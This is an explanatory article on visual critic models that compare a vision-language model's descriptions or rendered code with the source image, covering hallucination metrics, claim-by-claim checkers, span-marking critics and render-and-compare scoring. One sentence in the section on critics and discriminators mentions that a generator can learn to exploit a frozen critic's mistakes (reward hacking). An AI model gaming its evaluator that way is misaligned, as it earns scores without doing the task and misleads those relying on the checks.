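# Visual critic models: checking a generator's output against the source image

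## What a visual critic is and what it checks

A visual critic is a model that receives an image and another model's output about that image, and reports where the two disagree. The output can be a description, an answer to a question, or code that a program can turn back into a picture. Developers use critics to catch errors before anyone relies on the output, and to score outputs while training the model that produces them.

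Suppose a photograph shows exactly three apples, and a model writes, "There are five apples and a banana." *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (Kulakov, Solikhov and Bondarenko, 2026) uses this example to explain its critic's task. The critic should label "five" as a miscount and "a banana" as an invention, and leave "apples" unmarked. A more helpful report would add that the image shows three apples and no banana, which is enough to correct the sentence.

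The model that wrote the sentence is the *generator*, and the photograph is the *source image*. The *critic* has other names in the literature, including verifier, judge, evaluator and reward model. A *span* is a stretch of text that the critic marks as wrong. A *hallucination* is content in the output that the source image does not support. This includes things that are not in the image, such as the banana, and wrong descriptions of things that are, such as "five".

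An *omission* is content of the source image that the output should have included but did not. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) points out that captions are summaries, so nobody expects them to list every object in a scene. Whether a gap counts as an omission therefore depends on what the prompt asked for. Omissions are also awkward to report for a critic that works by marking spans of text, because a missing detail has no text to mark.

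### Why a generator writes what is not there

Most generators, and most critics, are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book, describes the usual design. An encoder cuts the image into small patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. These vectors, called visual tokens, go to a language model along with the words of the prompt. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models cheaper to run, gives the probability of a whole answer, which in slightly simpler notation is

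$$p(Y \mid V, T) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid V, T, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

Here $V$ is the set of visual tokens, $T$ is the prompt, and $y_j$ is the $j$-th of the answer's $L$ tokens. Each new token depends on the image, the prompt and the text so far, but the formula doesn't specify how much influence the image must have. If the earlier words already make one continuation very likely, the model can write it whether or not it matches the image.

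Rohrbach and colleagues describe a captioning model that wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork. They compared this caption with the predictions of two simpler models. One received only the image, and its top predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The other received only the preceding words, and its top predictions included "fork", so the error came from the language rather than the image. Across the captioning models they tested, those that hallucinated more also tended to make this kind of language-driven mistake.

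Early VLMs showed the same pattern. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that about half of the objects four such models invented were among the ten most common in MSCOCO, a large collection of labelled photographs that was the basis for most of the models' training data.

Newer models still do this, at least when the picture is unusual. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) made 554 pairs of images that differ in one countable feature, such as a normal rabbit and a rabbit with four ears, and asked 16 VLMs to count that feature. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on the altered images, the models gave the usual count for that kind of object. They gave the usual count more often when a part was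 missing (64–67% of the time) than when there were extras (22–36%).

When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names like "rabbit" in the question with generic words like "animal", the results hardly changed, so the wording probably isn't what suggests two ears. The model seems to recognise the animal in the picture and then recall a count instead of counting what is shown. A critic is usually a VLM itself, so it could accept "two ears" for the same reason that the generator wrote it.

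### What goes in and what comes out

Critics take fairly standard inputs. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), which tested several VLMs as critics, lists an instruction for the critic, the original prompt, the source image, and one or more outputs to judge. Some set-ups add a grading rubric, a list of aspects to grade separately, or a correct answer for reference.

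What comes back varies much more:

- **Accept or reject.** The apple sentence gets a reject, with no indication of which part is wrong.
- **A score.** This can be a single number or one per aspect, often with a written justification. Khan and colleagues found that critics sometimes describe an error in the justification and then fail to lower the score for it.
- **A choice between two outputs.** Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, give their critic an image, a question and two responses, and ask for the number of the better response or a statement that they are equally good. The winner can still be wrong: "four apples" should beat "five apples and a banana".
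- **A list of errors.** Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-ERM*, train a critic that returns a category, a severity score, a location and a description for each error. The critic of Kulakov and colleagues gives every character of the answer a probability of being part of a hallucination, and gives each span a type.

A list is the most informative of these. Its severity scores can be added up to give a single score, but the list can't be recovered from that score. A list is also the hardest to get right, partly because people disagree about where an error begins and ends. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on the competition that Kulakov and colleagues entered, and includes one annotated answer about a protest banner in Arabic. All the annotators marked the word "smiley" as wrong. Two thirds marked a long phrase about mathematical symbols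 on the banner, and a third began that span one word earlier. The competition uses these fractions as the correct answer, so a critic does best when its confidence that a span is wrong is close to the fraction of annotators who marked it.

A critic can receive the image without using it. Several teams in the competition entered detectors that read only the text, which are not visual critics in the sense used here. Kulakov and colleagues tested their own critic by removing the image or swapping in the wrong one. They measured overlap by dividing the number of characters marked by both the critic and the annotators by the number marked by either. On one set of English answers, the overlap was 0.422 with the right image, 0.297 with none and 0.183 with the wrong one. Marking nothing would have scored 0.213, because some answers contain no errors. Most of the critic's gain over marking nothing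 therefore comes from the image, though the wording of an answer evidently helps too. Kulakov and colleagues acknowledge that a detector trained without images might get more out of the wording than this test suggests.

All the outputs so far are *described* ones, so the critic compares sentences with a picture. Other generators produce *rendered* outputs. From a picture of a chart or table, the generator writes code or markup that should reproduce it, and a program runs the code to produce a second picture, the *rendering*. Liu and colleagues' critic compares the rendering with the source image and doesn't need to read the code. Unlike a description, a rendered output can fail because the code doesn't run, which leaves the critic no second picture to compare. The standard is also stricter, since a redrawn chart with a missing bar is wrong, whereas a caption may leave out most of a scene.

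### Counting a critic's mistakes

A critic can go wrong in two ways. A *missed error* is a wrong output, or a wrong part of one, that the critic accepts. A *false alarm* is correct content that the critic flags as wrong.

Suppose a critic checks 30 statements about some images, and 10 of the statements are wrong. It flags 8 statements, and 6 of those are wrong.

| | Critic flags it | Critic accepts it |
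|---|---|---|
| Statement is wrong (10) | 6 errors caught | 4 missed errors |
| Statement is correct (20) | 2 false alarms | 18 correctly accepted |

*Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 6/8 = 0.75. *Recall* is the share of real errors that the critic flags, here 6/10 = 0.60. A critic can reach perfect recall by flagging everything, and it can usually get high precision by flagging only the most blatant mistakes, so papers often combine the two in the *F1 score*:

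$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

When the critic returns errors in free text, someone or something has to decide whether a reported error is the same as a labelled one. Liu and colleagues use another language model for this.

Most papers call one of the two mistakes a "false positive", but they disagree on which. Liu and colleagues count mistakes among the flagged differences, so their false positives are false alarms, and the critic in the table has 2. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on testing the programs that grade answers during training, uses the term for a wrong answer that the grader accepts. By that definition, the same critic has 4 false positives. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) ask models whether an object is in an image, and a false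 positive is an absent object that the model reports as present.

The choice of positive class also changes the scores, so an F1 score means little unless the reader knows which class it is for. If "accept" is the positive class, the critic in the table has a precision of 18/22, a recall of 18/20 and an F1 of about 0.86 instead of 0.67 for the same judgments.

### CHAIR and POPE

The early automatic checks compared the objects a model mentioned with labels that people had attached to the image, without analyzing the image itself.

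Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in 2018. It covers the 80 types of object that MSCOCO labels. A program goes through the caption, maps synonyms to object types ("player" becomes "person"), and takes care that a "hot dog" does not count as a dog. It then checks each object against the image's labels and against captions that people wrote for the same image. There are two versions of the score:

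$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

One of their examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for an image without a bench. One of the three objects is invented, so CHAIR$_i$ is 0.33 and CHAIR$_s$ is 1. The caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles human-written ones. Another model's caption, which correctly left out the bench, scored only 0.54. In the main test, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the model.

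CHAIR would flag the banana in the apple sentence but miss the "five", since it ignores numbers. It also doesn't penalise omissions, so a generator can improve its score by describing less. When Li and colleagues asked the VLM LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images, the average length rose from 64 to 91 words, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%.

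POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) asks the model yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a car in the image?", instead of using a caption. It has 500 images, each with three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The absent objects are random, common in the dataset ("popular"), or often seen with objects in the image ("adversarial"). If models invent plausible objects, the adversarial questions should be the hardest, and they were. InstructBLIP, the best model tested, scored 88.7% on the random questions, 81.4% on the popular ones and 74.4% on the adversarial ones.

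POPE is much less sensitive to phrasing than CHAIR, but its main score is F1 with "yes" as the positive class, which can favor models that answer "yes" too often. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every popular and adversarial question. Its F1 was 67%, although its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

POPE's labels are also a problem. Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-check all of its images. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong (for instance, a mouse and keyboard labelled "laptop") and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Only 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong. Because the errors were mostly in the "yes" labels, they had favoured models that answer "yes" too readily. With corrected labels, the top model out of 17 dropped to tenth, and the twelfth rose to second.

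POPE scores, still common in papers on hallucination, are evidence about whether a model can tell which objects are present, but not about whether it gets their counts, colours or positions right. Neither method can check an output about a new image until a person or another program has labelled the image, which is the main practical reason to want a critic that reads the image itself.

### Critics and discriminators

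A critic can closely resemble a *discriminator*, one half of a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN for captions, the discriminator learns to tell human captions from generated ones while the generator learns to fool it, each adapting to the other. Rohrbach and colleagues tested a captioning model trained this way and found that 8.2% of its captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 10.7% for the same model without adversarial training. They suggest that people rarely mention objects that aren't in the image, so a hallucinated object helps the discriminator recognize a generated caption.

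That is a useful side effect, but a discriminator is trained to detect whether a person wrote the caption, while a critic checks whether the output matches the image. Developers usually train the critic beforehand and then freeze it. Liu and colleagues, for example, first train their critic on pairs of pictures with labelled differences, then update only the generator during reinforcement learning. Freezing the critic keeps the standard the same throughout the generator's training, but it also preserves the critic's mistakes, which the generator can learn to exploit (reward hacking). A discriminator could correct such mistakes because it continues to train alongside the generator.

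## Checking a written description against the image

CHAIR and POPE need labels for each image. The first critics that could check a description of a new image used other vision models instead of labels. They split the description into small claims and checked each one separately. Later critics mark the wrong words directly, or try to find the described object in the image.

### One claim at a time

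A *claim* is one statement in a description that a critic can check against the image by itself. "There are five apples and a banana" contains roughly three: there are apples, there are five of them, and there is a banana. The critic then works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into claims.
2. It turns each claim into a question, such as "How many apples are there?"
3. Other models answer the questions from the image. An object detector, which draws a box around everything that matches a given name, handles existence and counts. A text reader (OCR, for optical character recognition) handles writing in the picture. A VLM handles most of the rest, such as colours and actions.
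4. A language model or VLM compares the answers with the claims and gives a verdict on each.

For the apple photograph, the detector should return three boxes for "apple" and none for "banana". The critic can then identify two of the claims as wrong and get the right count from the boxes.

*Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) is an early version. A detector called Grounding DINO finds and counts objects, and BLIP-2, a small VLM, answers the other questions about the image. GPT-3.5 does the language work, including rewriting the description to fit the answers. On MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, these corrections raised four generators' colour scores by 47 to 78 points out of 200. Position scores rose by 20 points for one generator and by less than 7 for the others. Yin and colleagues suspect that BLIP-2 is weak at judging positions and that GPT-3.5 can't work them out from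 the detector's box coordinates.

*FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the same idea to score answers instead of correcting them. It first filters out interpretation, which made up nearly half of the text in the paper's sample. In "The image features a white bird, which is likely a swan", ChatGPT labels the first part as description and the second as interpretation, and only the first is split into claims. A VLM, LLaVA-1.5, then receives each claim with the question "Is this statement right according to the image?", and the score is the share of claims that get a yes. The answers contained 11.3 claims on average, while CHAIR found only 2.4 objects in each. The scores correlated with human ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.17 for CHAIR.

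The system with the most tools is UniHD, from *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4V or Gemini chooses the tools for each claim. For a claim about the colour of an athlete's uniform, the object detector gets the names "athlete" and "uniform", the VLM gets "What color is the uniform of the athlete on the right side?", and the text reader gets nothing. A web search covers claims that can't be checked from the picture. GPT-4V or Gemini then reviews all the evidence alongside the image and explains its verdict.

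The tools helped GPT-4V less than two worked examples did. On captions and answers to questions, the examples raised its F1 score, averaged over wrong and correct claims, from 75.0 to 79.1, and adding the tools raised it to 81.6. Most of the improvement from tools was on text in the image and facts about the world. Scores on attributes such as colour hardly improved, probably because the tool for checking them was the same VLM that gave the verdict.

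*OmniHallu* (2026) still uses this design, applying claim-level checking to descriptions and generated content across several modalities. It includes a benchmark of 10,000 human-verified samples.

### Where the steps go wrong

**Splitting.** The language model can invent, repeat or lose claims when it splits a description. Jing and colleagues found that 2% of the claims ChatGPT extracted from 100 answers were invented, but that figure leaves out repeated and missing claims. For "The two suitcases in the image are black", ChatGPT listed "There are two suitcases" twice. Using claims that people had corrected raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.48 to 0.58. Some of that gain may come from fixing the filter, which was right 91% of the time, but splitting errors evidently do more harm than the 2% suggests. UniHD's scores don't reflect these errors, since Chen and colleagues tested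 it on claims that came with their benchmark.

Yin and colleagues tell GPT-3.5 to extract only common, concrete objects, to name them by general category, and to write no questions about statements with words like "maybe" or "likely". This keeps the questions answerable but limits the errors the critic can catch. If a description calls a goose a swan, the extracted object might be "bird", and the detector will find a bird. Grounding DINO, unlike CHAIR, accepts names outside a fixed list, so part of the vocabulary limit comes from the prompt.

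Woodpecker's POPE results depend heavily on its detector. Before correction, the four generators answered "yes" for between 35% and 97% of the objects labeled as present, depending on the generator and question type. After correction, the range was 76% to 81%. The generator's own answer hardly mattered any more, and the pipeline denied about a fifth of these objects. Some of those denials may be right, given how many wrong "yes" labels Neuhaus and Hein found in POPE. Others probably occurred because the objects were small or partly hidden, although Yin and colleagues don't break the results down by size.

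Chen and colleagues describe two failures at the combining step. In one, GPT-4V relied on incorrect evidence from a tool. In the other, it kept its original answer even though the tool's evidence was correct.

Mistakes also accumulate over a long answer. LLaVA-1.5 judged 85% of claims correctly in Jing and colleagues' test. If its mistakes were independent, it would judge all 11 claims in a typical answer correctly only about 17% of the time. Running several models also takes time. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) lists low efficiency and reliance on external models among the open problems for such systems.

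### Asking a VLM to mark the wrong words

A strong VLM can skip the splitting step. It receives the image, the question and the whole answer, and marks whatever the image doesn't support. Its reply needs a fixed format so that a program can convert it into character positions.

In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) prompt the VLM to repeat the answer word for word, adding tags around the wrong spans. Each tag gives an error type and one of three confidence levels, which represent agreement by one, two or all three of three annotators. They tell the VLM to tag the smallest piece of text that contains the error, and to use a low-confidence tag when in doubt.

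They ran five such critics, built on models from four families. Four were fine-tuned on the competition's data, and the fifth received six similar examples with each answer. The critics then vote on every character $c$:

$$\text{prob}(c) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{j=1}^{5} p_j(c)$$

$p_j(c)$ is critic $j$'s confidence that character $c$ is part of an error, or zero if the critic didn't mark that character. The system drops any character that only one critic marked.

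SHROOM-Visions ranks systems partly by how well their probabilities correlate, character by character, with the share of annotators who marked each character. The committee came first in French, Italian and Chinese and second in English, with an average correlation of 0.573. Requiring three votes instead of two lowered the average to 0.537. The two-vote rule suits the data better because 80–86% of the characters that count as errors were marked by only one of the three annotators. The exact ranks mean less than the scores. Vázquez and colleagues found that resampling the test answers could move the top English team anywhere from first to tenth.

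Two of the five critics were Gemma 4, one fine-tuned and the other prompted with the six examples, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what training adds. On Ehsan and colleagues' held-out labelled data, averaged over the four languages, the fine-tuned version had a correlation of 0.474 and the prompted one 0.432. Their overlap with the annotators' spans was nearly the same (0.426 and 0.417). Training therefore seems to have helped mostly with judging how many annotators would mark something, and less with finding it.

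### A small classifier and a large judge

Another approach is to train a small model to label every token. *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions* (Schwartz, 2026) combines a 4-billion-parameter VLM trained this way with a prompted critic, a 397-billion-parameter VLM from the same family. The critic works *zero-shot*, meaning it gets instructions but no training for the task, and returns a list of quoted spans with their error types.

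Both models also receive any text that an OCR program finds in the image. Schwartz added this because the small model's image encoder reads large, clean text well but has trouble with small print, stylised lettering and partly covered words. The judge's instructions warn that the OCR text may contain mistakes.

The classifier doesn't write anything. It processes the finished answer along with the image, and Schwartz reads off its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. For token $t$, the input to the final labelling step is

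$$z_t = [\,h_t,\ h_{t-1}\,]$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state of that token and $h_{t-1}$ that of the token before it, both from layer 16 of 32. A small network turns $z_t$ into six probabilities, one for each of the competition's five error types and one for "no error". The probability that the token is wrong is one minus the last of these.

The final step mixes the classifier's probability $p_S$ with the judge's probability $p_L$ at each character:

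$$p = 0.8\,p_S + 0.2\,p_L$$

Schwartz measured most of the ingredients on validation data, a tenth of the labelled answers that the models didn't train on:

| Version | Average correlation (validation) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.451 |
| With synthetic errors added to the training data | 0.457 |
| With OCR text as well | 0.467 |
| Combined with the judge | 0.470 |

These gains are small. Schwartz trained each version only once, and adding the synthetic data moved some single-language scores by up to 0.023, so a gain of 0.01 could be noise. The evidence for OCR is somewhat stronger. In a separate English comparison, the classifier improved mainly on the answers whose images contained readable text (0.021 on 149 of 401 answers). OCR also raised the judge's average from 0.264 to 0.303, with gains in all four languages.

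The choice of layer made a bigger difference in early tests that didn't fine-tune the VLM itself. Reading the current token from layer 16 gave a score of 0.372, against 0.333 from the input layer. The previous token seems to add very little. Replacing it with a second copy of the current token lowered the score by at most 0.008 in English. Schwartz also shuffled the previous tokens, which lowered the score by 0.049, but shuffling gives the classifier misleading information, so the drop is weaker evidence that the correct tokens help.

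On the competition's hidden test set, the classifier averaged 0.454 and the judge 0.355, most likely because the classifier had been trained on more than 13,000 annotated answers. From these it could learn where annotators start and end a span and which mistakes they tend to disagree about, and matching them on either raises the correlation. The judge had only a short definition of each error type, and its coarse probabilities covered whole spans. The Gemma 4 comparison also supports this explanation.

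The judge was behind by 0.12 to 0.14 in every language except English, where the averages imply that it led by about 0.02 at most. That is close to a tie, but the disappearance of such a large gap still needs explaining, and Schwartz doesn't give a cause. Ehsan and colleagues note that the English answers are longer and that annotators agree on them less, so the classifier may have had less of a pattern to learn. The judge may also just be better in English, and no experiment separates the two explanations.

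The judge did better on the test set than on the validation data, where it averaged 0.287. Schwartz attributes this to cleaner labels in the test set. Another possible reason is that people deliberately wrote errors into about a third of the test answers but none of the training or validation data. Those errors may be easier to recognise without knowing the annotators' habits. They are equally common in all four languages, though, so they don't explain the English result by themselves.

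Combining the models raised the test average to about 0.485, 0.031 above the classifier alone. On the validation data, the judge had added almost nothing.

A token classifier can also use the hidden states of the generator itself, if the developer has access to them. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, found that when a generator writes the name of an object that is present, its attention tends to settle on one region of the image. When the object is absent, the attention is more scattered. They measure the scatter at each layer as

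$$\text{ADS} = (1 - m) \times H$$

where $m$ is the share of attention that falls on compact regions and $H$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how evenly the remaining attention spreads over the image. Their detector combines this with a measure of how closely the word matches its best-matching patches, and reaches up to 90% accuracy. It only judges object words, however, so it could flag "banana" but has no verdict on "five".

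### Looking for the description in the image

VBackChecker, the critic in *Seeing is Believing* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), checks a description by trying to locate in the image what the text describes. It combines a 7-billion-parameter VLM with a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel. The VLM produces an "accept" or "reject" marker for each description. If the marker is "accept", the segmentation model outlines the object, and if it is "reject", the VLM generates an explanation of what doesn't match.

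Wrong descriptions are hard to catch because something in the image often matches part of them. Guo and colleagues give the example of a query about a "person in white", which GSVA, an earlier model of this type, accepted for a picture of a person in black near a white wall. They trained VBackChecker on 300,000 correct descriptions and 500,000 altered ones so that it would reject such partial matches.

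They tested it on 3,000 descriptions of objects, written by 18 different models and checked by people:

| Critic | Wrong descriptions caught | Correct descriptions accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBackChecker | 64.1% | 60.9% | 62.5% |
| FaithScore | 75.3% | 44.6% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 31.4% | 93.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o, with an explanation | 53.8% | 81.6% | 68.3% |

Guo and colleagues describe this as rivalling GPT-4o, which is generous, since GPT-4o was ahead in both versions and is now an old model. VBackChecker's accuracy of 62.5% is also not far above the roughly 50% that guessing would give, and it rejected 39% of the correct descriptions. Its main strength is that it works about equally well on different types of error. It caught 63% to 65% of wrong objects, attributes and relations, while GPT-4o with explanations caught 62% of wrong objects but only 43%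 of wrong attributes and 39% of wrong relations.

The VLM clearly benefited from learning to draw the outlines. When the same VLM was trained on the same descriptions without outlines, it scored 57.3% and accepted only a third of the correct descriptions. The outlines also let a person see at a glance which object the critic matched.

Some statements don't suit this method. "There is no dog" leaves nothing to outline, and "five apples" might produce a neat outline of three apples. The test has no separate category for miscounts or misread text, so it doesn't measure how often these errors occur.

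### Cost, location and coverage

| Method | Cost of checking | What it can point to | Errors it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim | Several model calls per answer; about 4 seconds for a long answer with FaithScore | A claim, plus boxes in the image if it uses a detector | Whatever the splitting step extracts and a tool can check |
| Prompted VLM | One call to a large model; 24 GPU-hours for Schwartz's test set | Characters in the text | Any type that the prompt describes |
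| Token classifier | One pass through a small model; 1.5 GPU-hours for the same test set | Characters in the text | Types with enough training examples |
| Locating the description | One 7-billion-parameter model | Pixels for accepted text, an explanation for rejected text | Mainly objects, attributes and relations |

The classifier takes little compute to run, but building it took much more. Schwartz's training run took about 4 GPU-hours, while generating the synthetic errors with the 397-billion-parameter model took about 363. Because those errors added only 0.006 on the validation data, leaving them out seems the better choice.

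Besides their committee, Ehsan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hidden states of a single VLM with 8 billion parameters. On their held-out data, the classifier had an average overlap of 0.416 with the annotators' spans, against 0.449 for the committee, and a correlation of 0.446, against 0.505. The committee needs five passes through large models, so the classifier is a reasonable choice when compute is limited.

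Some errors are much easier than others for critics that mark text. The committee's correlation was 0.55 for misread text and 0.44 for miscounts, but 0.40 for inventions and 0.36 for wrong descriptions of things that are present. A wrong number or a misread sign is usually short and definite, whereas people can disagree about how much of a sentence to mark when it includes an invented object. Claim-by-claim critics avoid that question by judging whole claims, but a user who wants the exact words has to trace the claim back to the text.

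None of the four methods reports omissions. Jing and colleagues suggest partly making up for this by reporting the average length of a generator's answers next to its FaithScore.

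## Checking a rendered output against the source image

Omissions are easier to catch when the output is code that draws a picture. The critic can compare the rendering (the picture that the code produces) with the source image, and a bar missing from a chart shows up as a gap. This method is called *render-and-compare*.

Charts usually come from Python plotting code, tables from Markdown or HTML, web pages from HTML, and drawings from SVG, a format that describes a picture as shapes with coordinates and colours.

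### Different code, same picture

The rendered output and the source are both images, so nobody has to split a text into claims or decide where a wrong phrase begins. Comparing images also avoids a problem with comparing code, since many programs can draw the same picture. For example, one program might draw a red bar directly, while another draws a blue bar and covers it with a red one.

*What You See Is What You Get* (2026), a paper on turning charts into code, argues that a score should depend only on what can be determined from the image. When one bar hides another, the image shows only the front bar's colour, so a score that compares colours in the plotting commands can penalise a chart that looks exactly right. Resolution also limits how precisely a critic can check values. If an axis from 0 to 100 is 400 pixels tall, each pixel covers 0.25 units, so a critic has no basis for objecting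 to 62.1 where the original data had 62.2.

Small visual differences can matter a lot. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) gives the example of a plot used to teach how position relates to velocity. Moving one data point or changing an axis label may change the lesson, while a different background pattern might be harmless. A score that only measures how similar the images look will misjudge some of these cases.

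### Text distance and image embeddings

The cheapest scores never look at the rendering. *Edit distance* counts the characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the generator's markup into the correct markup. *TEDS* (tree-edit-distance similarity) does something similar for tables. It treats the markup as a tree, in which a table contains rows and rows contain cells, and counts changes to the nodes of that tree:

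$$\text{TEDS} = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of turning one tree into the other}}{\text{number of nodes in the larger tree}}$$

Liu and colleagues show a table that scores 0.92 on TEDS although its rendering has the wrong header hierarchy and wrong numbers. High scores like this are easy to get because the formula divides by the size of the whole table. Another of their examples, a table of geothermal power projects, has about 71 nodes (60 cells, ten rows and the table itself). In the generated version, the row for the Landau project has "Germany (EU)" under "Type" and "Commercial" under "Country". Sorting the table by country will give a wrong result, but the swap changes only two cells, so it lowers TEDS by at most 2/71, or about 0.03.

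Text distance also needs the correct markup. Developers have that for their training and test data, but not for a new screenshot.

*Image embeddings* need only the two pictures. An encoder turns each picture into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\phi(x) \cdot \phi(\hat{x})}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert \, \lVert \phi(\hat{x}) \rVert}$$

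Here $x$ is the source image, $\hat{x}$ is the rendering and $\phi$ is the encoder. Two common encoders are DINO, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. DINO is trained to produce similar vectors for several crops and distorted copies of the same image. CLIP's captions rarely mention exact positions, so its training does little to make it encode them.

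For photographs this is mostly an advantage, since moving a dog 20 pixels to the left doesn't change what it is. But if the top of a bar moves by 20 pixels on the axis described above, the bar's value is wrong by 5 units. Liu and colleagues show a chart with a DINO similarity above 0.99 that has errors in its colour bar, bubble positions and y-axis.

That case shows that a rendering can score 0.99 and still be wrong. DINO could still be useful for ranking charts, because two versions of the same chart share most of their layout, so their scores are probably both close to 1. A chart with no errors might get 0.999. Liu and colleagues don't report how well TEDS or DINO ranks renderings by the seriousness of their errors, which would be the direct test. Their training results suggest that DINO carries some information, since using it as the training signal improved a generator on charts, though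 it made the same generator worse on tables.

### A critic that lists the differences

Visual-ERM, a critic by Liu and colleagues, is an 8-billion-parameter VLM fine-tuned on about 340,000 pairs of pictures with annotated differences. The model is told which picture is the original and which is the generated version, and is prompted to list all the discrepancies. The same language model processes both pictures together, so the critic can relate a label in one to the corresponding label in the other. Embeddings don't allow this, because the encoder compresses each picture separately before they are compared.

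The critic replies in JSON, a text format that programs can read. For a chart, the reply gives the number of errors in each category, followed by a list with four fields per error:

- **Category**, from a short list that depends on the kind of picture.
- **Severity**, from 1 to 3. A 1 barely affects reading, a 2 needs correcting by hand before anyone relies on the picture, and a 3 breaks the structure or could seriously mislead.
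- **Location**, such as "Legend" or "Left subplot title". For tables, this is part of the description.
- **Description**, a short statement of what is wrong.

The instructions for labelling the chart training data are to judge only what is visible and to ignore tiny pixel differences, such as how smoothly a program draws the edge of a line. The critic should therefore return an empty list for a faithful chart, even if the two images don't match pixel for pixel.

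One of the paper's annotated examples, a three-dimensional bar chart of regions and months, shows the kind of report the critic should write:

| Category | Severity | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 3 | The West region reaches about 120 in March in the source image, but the rendering peaks at about 90 |
| Style | 2 | The source image has a colour for each region, but the rendering has only gold bars |
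| Text | 1 | The rendering adds the axis labels "Month" and "Region" |
| Data | 3 | The relative sizes of the bars are wrong |

A generator could act on most of this, but not on "0.92". The severities add up to 9, but both data entries are largely about the same wrong bar heights, so the total depends partly on how many entries the annotator splits a mistake into. Annotators also miss errors. The printed annotation for the geothermal table includes the swap in the Landau row but omits a second swap, between capacity and plant type, in the Ogachi row. Visual-ERM itself has an F1 of only about 0.42 on the paper's own benchmark under strict matching.

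| | Text distance | Image embeddings | Visual-ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the output with | The correct markup | The source image | The source image |
| Returns | One number | One number | A list of errors |
| Typical weakness | Equivalent code loses points, and a few serious errors cost little in a large table | Small shifts and wrong text barely change the score | It can miss or invent differences |
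| Time per training step | 0.15 hours | 0.24 hours | 0.17 hours |

Liu and colleagues measured these times while training a generator with each score. DINO was the slowest, despite being a much smaller model than Visual-ERM, because they cut large images into many pieces to make its score more precise.

Visual-ERM doesn't receive the code, so it can report that a title is too small but not which line sets the font size. *Figures as Programs* (2026), which describes a system for making scientific figures in SVG, gives its critic both the rendering and the code. Overflowing text and misaligned arrows may be visible only in the rendering. Once the critic finds such a defect, it can use the code to identify the element responsible and suggest new coordinates or a new font size. The critic also works through a fixed checklist of defects and their repairs. The system builds this checklist beforehand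 by rendering generated figures and prompting the critic to identify recurring defects.

*Figma2Code* (2026) does something similar for web pages. Its critic compares the rendered page with a screenshot of the design and checks the HTML against a structured list of the design's colours, fonts and spacing. For each mismatch, it returns an issue type, a description and a suggested fix. Access to the code helps with repairs, but it could bring back the problem of penalising code that is merely different. Basing the verdict on the images and using the code only to locate the fix would avoid that.

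### Drawing a picture from a caption

A caption can be checked by having a text-to-image model draw it and comparing the result with the source image. If the caption is accurate and detailed, the two images should look similar. For the apple photograph, "five apples and a banana" should produce a visibly different picture, and so should "some fruit", which is true but leaves out most of the content. This method can therefore penalise omissions, unlike the critics that check a description word by word.

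Cui, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation*, introduced a score of this kind called CAMScore. It draws the caption with a model called FLUX.1 and compares the drawing with the original at three levels:

- **Pixels.** It measures the difference in colour at each point.
- **Meaning.** It takes the cosine similarity of the two pictures' CLIP embeddings.
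- **Objects.** A detector finds the objects in both pictures, and an algorithm pairs them up so that the total cost is as low as possible. The cost of a pair is one minus the cosine similarity of the two objects' embeddings. CAMScore then compares the positions and depths of the paired objects.

A small neural network, trained on human ratings of captions, combines the results into one score.

If the original contains more objects than the drawing, each missing object adds the maximum penalty of 1. The paper doesn't describe a penalty for extra objects. As written, the object level would penalize a caption for omitting two apples but not for inventing a banana, which other parts of the score would have to catch.

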